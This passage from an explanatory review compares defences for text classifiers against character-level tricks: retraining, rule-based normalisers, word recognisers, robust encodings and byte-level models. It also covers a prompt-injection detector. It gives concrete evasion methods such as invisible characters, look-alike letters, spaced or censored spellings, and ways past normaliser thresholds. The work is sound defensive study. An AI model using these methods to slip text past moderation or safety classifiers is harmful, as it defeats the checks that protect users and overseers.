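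The computing bill for retraining a classifier the size of M3 is well below the wages for a human round. Vidgen and colleagues needed up to about a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs) for each model, and they trained six versions of M3 to find the best weight for the new data. If a GPU costs £2 an hour to rent, one version costs at most about £384 and all six at most about £2,300. Adding the altered texts would lengthen each run by nearly three quarters if training time grows in proportion to the number of texts. Goldzycher and colleagues trained and evaluated a larger model in about 40 minutes on a single GPU, with far less data. Retraining a large model can still be expensive and harm the environment, as Bitton and colleagues point out.

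Regression tests may take more care than money, because a higher average can hide a serious loss in one category. When Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 of the edited examples from round 4, overall accuracy on HateCheck rose by 1.3 points, but the share of direct threats that the model caught fell from 94% to 56%. That share returned to 94% with the full set of examples from all four rounds.

The same tests show that a round can help with one kind of altered spelling and harm another. After all four rounds, the German model caught 70% of hateful sentences with spaces between letters, up from 48%. Its accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups also rose, from 36% to 94%, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. But it caught only 82% of hateful sentences with swapped letters, down from 96%. A developer therefore has to test every kind of alteration separately,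 on both harmless and hateful texts, even if the new training data concerns only one kind.

Bitton and colleagues do not estimate the cost of redeployment, which must vary greatly between companies. A platform with separate classifiers for hate speech, misinformation and other violations has to retrain, test and redeploy each one, whereas a single rule that cleans text before it reaches the classifiers could work for all of them.

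## Does cleaning the text before classification work better?

Cleaning almost perfectly reverses some alterations, such as zero-width characters, decorative fonts and look-alike letters from other alphabets, and for these it works far better than retraining. Simple cleaning rules help much less with inserted punctuation and spaces, and hardly at all with typing errors. On 98 texts that security specialists altered by hand, cleaning helped less than the rounds of retraining.

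A normaliser is a program that restores altered text to ordinary characters before it reaches the tokeniser. The classifier stays unchanged. When a new trick appears, a developer adds a rule instead of collecting data and retraining.

### The Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton and colleagues' Adversarial Text Normalizer uses string rules and no neural network. To undo inserted characters, it splits a text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring any at the beginning or end. If the count is below a threshold, or the word looks like a web address, it leaves the word alone. Otherwise it replaces the marks with spaces, deletes surplus spaces and joins runs of single letters. In the review "The s.o.u.p was exce11ent and we w i l l come back", "s.o.u.p" becomes "s o u p" and then "soup", and "w i l l" becomes "will".

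The program undoes character replacements using tables that pair Unicode characters with the keyboard characters they imitate. It swaps every match back, so a Gothic "H" becomes an ordinary "H". Bitton and colleagues list keyboard look-alikes among the attacks their program supports, but it leaves their own example, "Th!s is @ugmented tex7", unchanged, and they later say it doesn't cover this alteration. The "exce11ent" in the review would therefore probably stay unchanged too.

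The program also restores censored words. It uses a list, drawn from flagged content, of toxic terms that users often censor. For each term, it looks for strings of the same length that have the same first and last letters but punctuation in place of some of the letters between. This rule turns "k!ll" back into "kill". It would miss "k\*\*\*" and "k#\*!", which Bitton and colleagues also give as examples of censorship, because the last letter is replaced too.

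The normaliser cleans about 77 texts per second on a server with an ordinary Intel processor. At that rate, a million posts would take about 3.6 hours.

The table shows what cleaning did for M4. The HateCheck figures are again recall, converted from the published scores.

| Alteration | Four-round test, macro F1 before cleaning | After | HateCheck recall before cleaning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
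| None | 81.1 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Zero-width characters | 49.0 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 97.5 |
| Decorative fonts | 51.1 | 80.0 | 37.8 | 97.2 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 58.1 | 80.0 | 74.5 | 97.2 |
| Inserted punctuation | 49.2 | 63.4 | 43.0 | 80.7 |
| Inserted spaces | 46.9 | 52.5 | 18.2 | 49.3 |
| Typing errors | 59.9 | 60.3 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Words split apart | 58.4 | 58.8 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| Look-alike keyboard characters | 52.4 | 52.8 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
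| Words run together | 78.3 | 78.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

How much of the score cleaning recovers seems to depend on how ambiguous the alteration is. A zero-width character has almost no legitimate use inside an English word, so the program can delete every one it finds. Spaces are more ambiguous because they also separate words. "To get her" may be three words, or it may be "together" with two spaces inserted, and only the rest of the sentence can show which. Inserted punctuation causes the same problem once the program has turned the marks into spaces. Cleaning even lowered M3's score on text with inserted spaces by 1.3 points. Bitton and colleagues suggest this may be because the program removes only some of the added spaces.

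Cleaning can only restore the performance a classifier already had on ordinary text. When zero-width characters are removed, M1, which was trained on no hard examples, rises from 35.0 to only 58.4, while M4 reaches 81.1. The benefit of the rounds, which had largely disappeared on altered text, therefore returns in full once the original characters are restored. Results in NLI are similar. On the round 1 test of *Adversarial NLI*, cleaning raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 35.5% to 61.8% with zero-width characters and from 40.0% to 60.5% with decorative fonts, compared with 62.1% on unaltered text. With inserted punctuation, accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 40.4%.

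Bitton also co-created AugLy, the library that produced the alterations, so the normaliser's tables may fit AugLy's characters unusually well. But other teams have since obtained similar results. In Creanga and Dinu's tests, a look-alike attack got 41% of texts past their detector. NFKC conversion made no difference, but an explicit table of look-alikes cut the figure to 2%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, reports that deleting zero-width characters restored 97% of documents byte for byte. One detector had wrongly labelled 98.5% of human texts containing these invisible characters as machine-written, and the cleaning reduced this to 1%.

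Cleaning rules can also do more than those of Bitton and colleagues. The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* has a normaliser that turns digits back into letters, shortens repeated characters and repairs spaced-out words, while leaving web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. Six alterations lowered the classifier's average score by 9 points, and cleaning recovered 6.9 of those points. With cleaning, the alterations changed 3.0% of predictions instead of 8.7%. But the developers wrote both the attacks and the rules that reverse them. They call their measurement "a partly closed loop" and do not claim that it shows protection against an attacker who adapts.

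### Attackers who know the rules

Bitton and colleagues claim some protection of this kind, based on their session with security specialists, who could read the normaliser's code during the second half. Cleaning raised the five models' average score on the resulting 98 texts from 39.5 to 41.3.

All 98 texts are hateful, so the scores convert to recall in the same way as those on HateCheck. Each of the ten published scores then converts to within a few hundredths of a whole number of texts, which is strong evidence that the conversion is right. Bitton and colleagues do not report the counts below, which are calculated from the published scores.

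| Model | Texts caught without cleaning (of 98) | Texts caught with cleaning (of 98) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 47 | 55 |
| M2 | 67 | 69 |
| M3 | 65 | 69 |
| M4 | 71 | 76 |
| Trained on all rounds | 73 | 78 |

Retraining helped more than cleaning here. Without cleaning, M4 caught 24 more texts than M1, while cleaning added only eight texts for M1 and five for M4. With so few texts, a gain of five is barely distinguishable from no gain. These results don't seem to support the claim that the normaliser provides "sufficient robustness gains" against adaptive attackers.

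The comparison favours retraining in some ways. In the second half of the session, the specialists were trying to defeat the normaliser, not M4. The test also included no harmless texts, so M4's apparent tendency to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate would raise its score. Nobody ran the models on plain versions of the same texts, so some of the 22 that M4 missed after cleaning might have been missed in perfect spelling too.

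Bitton and colleagues do not report the two halves of the session separately. If the texts from the first half were easier to clean, the gain against people who had read the code was even smaller than the overall gain. Bitton and colleagues attribute the modest result to the many texts with typing errors and keyboard look-alikes, which the rules do not repair. Anyone who reads the rules could also find ways around them. If the threshold is two marks, for example, "so.up" passes through unchanged. "s.o.u.p.com" might also pass, because it looks like a web address.

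The main argument for cleaning is that a developer could close such gaps within hours. The red-team session could not test this, because the specialists attacked a single version that the defenders had no chance to update.

### Recognising misspelled words

Repairing a typing error requires knowing which words exist and which one fits the sentence. An earlier experiment, in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), suggests that character-level attacks are harder for a spell-checker to detect than Goyal and colleagues claim. Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews by changing one or two characters per review, trying every permitted change until one altered the label. They could add, drop, swap or replace letters, but only inside words of at least four letters, so the reviews remained readable. Of 50 attacked reviews that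 people read, 48 had kept their sentiment.

As a defence, Pruthi and colleagues placed a small network in front of the classifier to predict the intended word at each position in the sentence. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. It also uses the neighbouring words. Its vocabulary contains only the 10,000 most common words in the reviews. For other words, the researchers tried leaving them unchanged, passing them to a larger recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, and replacing them with the neutral word "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

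| Defence | No attack | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Repeated training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recogniser, unknown words sent to the larger one | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
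| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Repeatedly training on successful attacks, which automates the hard-example rounds, barely helped. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models could not handle misspellings of words that had not been misspelled in training. Correcting the text with a word-recognition model before classification recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to a single character-level change.

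The version of the recogniser that writes "a" was the best defence, even though it got 10.6% of words wrong. The version that consults the larger vocabulary got only 6.9% wrong but protected the classifier slightly less well. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by altering a word, divided by the number of alterations tried. An attacker has few ways to influence the classifier if every strange spelling turns into "a", but if the recogniser makes a different guess for each spelling, one of those guesses may fool the classifier.

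When the task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone kept the 89% and still gave 84.5% under a one-character attack, compared with 60% without a defence. This test used only 200 examples, so small differences between the versions mean little. Replacing unknown words seems riskier in hate speech detection, because a recogniser trained on older text will not know new slurs.

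### Encodings with a guarantee

A word recogniser can still guess wrong, and an attacker can search for misspellings that cause these errors. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) counters this by replacing words with codes that misspellings can hardly change. It starts with 100,000 common words and groups those that can turn into the same misspelling. For example, one edit can turn either "at" or "aunt" into "aut". If the two words share a code, "aut" can have that code too, so these edits don't change the classifier's input.

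The classifier then cannot distinguish "at" from "aunt" either. Putting the whole dictionary into one group would protect fully against misspellings, but it would make the classifier useless. Jones and colleagues therefore balance stability (a word and its misspellings should map to few codes) against fidelity (common words should have different codes).

A sentence has so few possible encodings that a program can check all of them. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings if the attacker may make one edit in every word. For 66% of the film reviews in the test, all the permitted misspellings shared a single encoding. Accuracy measured this way is therefore guaranteed against every permitted attack. The figures for other defences come from a limited search for attacks, so they are probably too high. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six tasks.

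| System | No attack | Limited search | Every permitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computable |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computable |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computable |
| BERT with encodings, maximum stability | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with encodings, balanced | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary text by 10 points on average, and by more than 15 on the NLI dataset MNLI, where it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. If all mistakes matter equally, the balanced encodings would reduce total errors only when attackers misspell more than about 13% of all texts in the most damaging way possible. On a forum with little abuse, the share of attacked texts is far lower. A moderator might accept a lower threshold because the attacked texts matter most, but 10 points is a large loss for a platform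 whose users mostly write normally.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that make at most one edit per word. An edit can insert a letter but not a full stop or an invisible character. Rules like those of Bitton and colleagues could first remove such characters, but neither team tested the combination.

### Models that read characters or bytes

Developers can do without a fixed vocabulary instead of repairing text for the tokeniser. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind used in Google's Perspective service. The model reads text as bytes, the numbers in which computers store it. At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes and mixes them according to their scores, then halves the length of the sequence. It learns how to group letters during training, so words don't have to match entries in a list. Lees and colleagues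 chose this design partly because fixed vocabularies handle misspellings, emoji and disguised words poorly.

Their smaller model, with 102 million parameters, averaged 0.910 across twelve languages on comments from real traffic, where 1 is a perfect score. A multilingual BERT with a vocabulary built for such comments averaged 0.840, though it scored slightly higher on English (0.982 to 0.977). Lees and colleagues report that the new model also matched or beat strong alternatives on disguised comments, but they call the task of withstanding such attacks "ongoing".

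Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the basic idea. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares CANINE, a character-level network, with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. When the noise affected characters, CANINE kept 70% of its performance at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, while the other three kept between 49% and 55%. When the noise affected whole words, all four kept 85% to 90%, which is good evidence that the difference comes from how the networks split words. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a model that combines bytes with whole words also withstood scrambled and missing letters better than a model with a tokeniser. The model with a tokeniser lost three times as much accuracy when the text was all in capitals.

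Such models may also learn more from altered training data. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) compares the language model Llama with a version converted to read bytes. Both were trained on altered text and tested on choosing the best ending for a short passage. On text with spaces between the letters, the original's accuracy stayed at 46.6% after ten passes through the training data, while the byte version's rose from 48.8% to 56.1%. This fits the hate speech results, in which training on spaced-out words helped RoBERTa very little.

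A network that reads bytes still receives different input when someone swaps in a look-alike letter or inserts an invisible character. The Latin "a" is one byte, its Cyrillic look-alike is two, and a zero-width space is three. Reading bytes only keeps the alteration from changing how the rest of the word is split into tokens.

Pruthi and colleagues found that a character-level classifier was more fragile than a word-level one. A single edit chosen by an attacker lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, while the word-level classifier fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-level classifier treats nearly all misspellings of a word as the same unknown word, whereas the character-level one receives each as a different input, which gives the attacker more to try. The character-level classifier was a small network without the general pretraining of newer models, so its results may not apply to them.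 But the newer results above come from fixed kinds of noise, and a model that withstands noise on average may still fail against an attacker who searches for its weak point.

Byte-level models also take more compute to run and train. The byte-level model in *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, lost very little accuracy on misspelled text but needed more pieces per word than any other model tested. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still struggle to match the training efficiency and performance of models with ordinary tokenisers.

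A less demanding option is to modify the existing tokeniser. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a Meta model card from the Llama 4 generation of 2025, describes a classifier that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Meta changed its tokeniser to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. In Meta's private test, the new version catches 97.5% of English attacks when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. However, Meta credits the rise to a new training objective and gives no separate result for the tokeniser, so outsiders can't tell how much that change contributed. Meta also warns that attackers may develop ways around the classifier.

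### What cleaning can damage

Cleaning unaltered text did almost no harm on Bitton and colleagues' English test sets. M4's score did not fall, and no NLI model lost more than 0.6 points. These sets contain little text that a normaliser is likely to damage, and Bitton and colleagues leave other languages to future work.

A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would change the Russian word "сор" (litter) into "cop". The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text, strips the marks from accented letters, which would turn the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). It also deletes every Unicode format character. Attackers use these characters to break up words, but Persian spelling requires one of them inside many words. Another joins separate emoji into one, such as a woman and a laptop into a woman technologist. A platform with users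 in many countries would therefore have to identify the language first, or convert a letter only when the rest of the word is in another alphabet.

A short list of look-alike characters can work better than a long one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compares Unicode's full list with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs. The full list removed 98% of the substituted characters and the short table removed 62%, but only the short table restored detection, to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. The full list also changed 15% of the unaltered documents in one collection, five times as many as the short table. It increased false accusations against human writers for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

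Cleaning can also spoil training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* originally cleaned both the training texts and the texts to be classified, but found that this removed the altered examples the classifier would have learned from. It now trains on raw text and cleans only at classification time. A team that adds altered text to its training data and then normalises all of it would likewise remove the examples it had added.

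Someone also has to maintain the cleaning rules. Kurita and colleagues object that hand-made lists of disguised words do not scale, and that attackers can easily get around inflexible rules. This objection is strongest for the list of censored words, since slang changes constantly and each language needs its own list. It is weaker for invisible characters, where a single rule covers a whole Unicode category.

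Unlike retraining, cleaning delays the classification of every text. Bitton and colleagues ruled out any method that requires understanding words because it would take too much computing. Their method's 13-millisecond delay would add about a seventh to the 92 milliseconds that Meta's larger guard classifier takes to process a prompt of maximum length on a powerful graphics processor. It would add about two thirds to the smaller version's 19 milliseconds.
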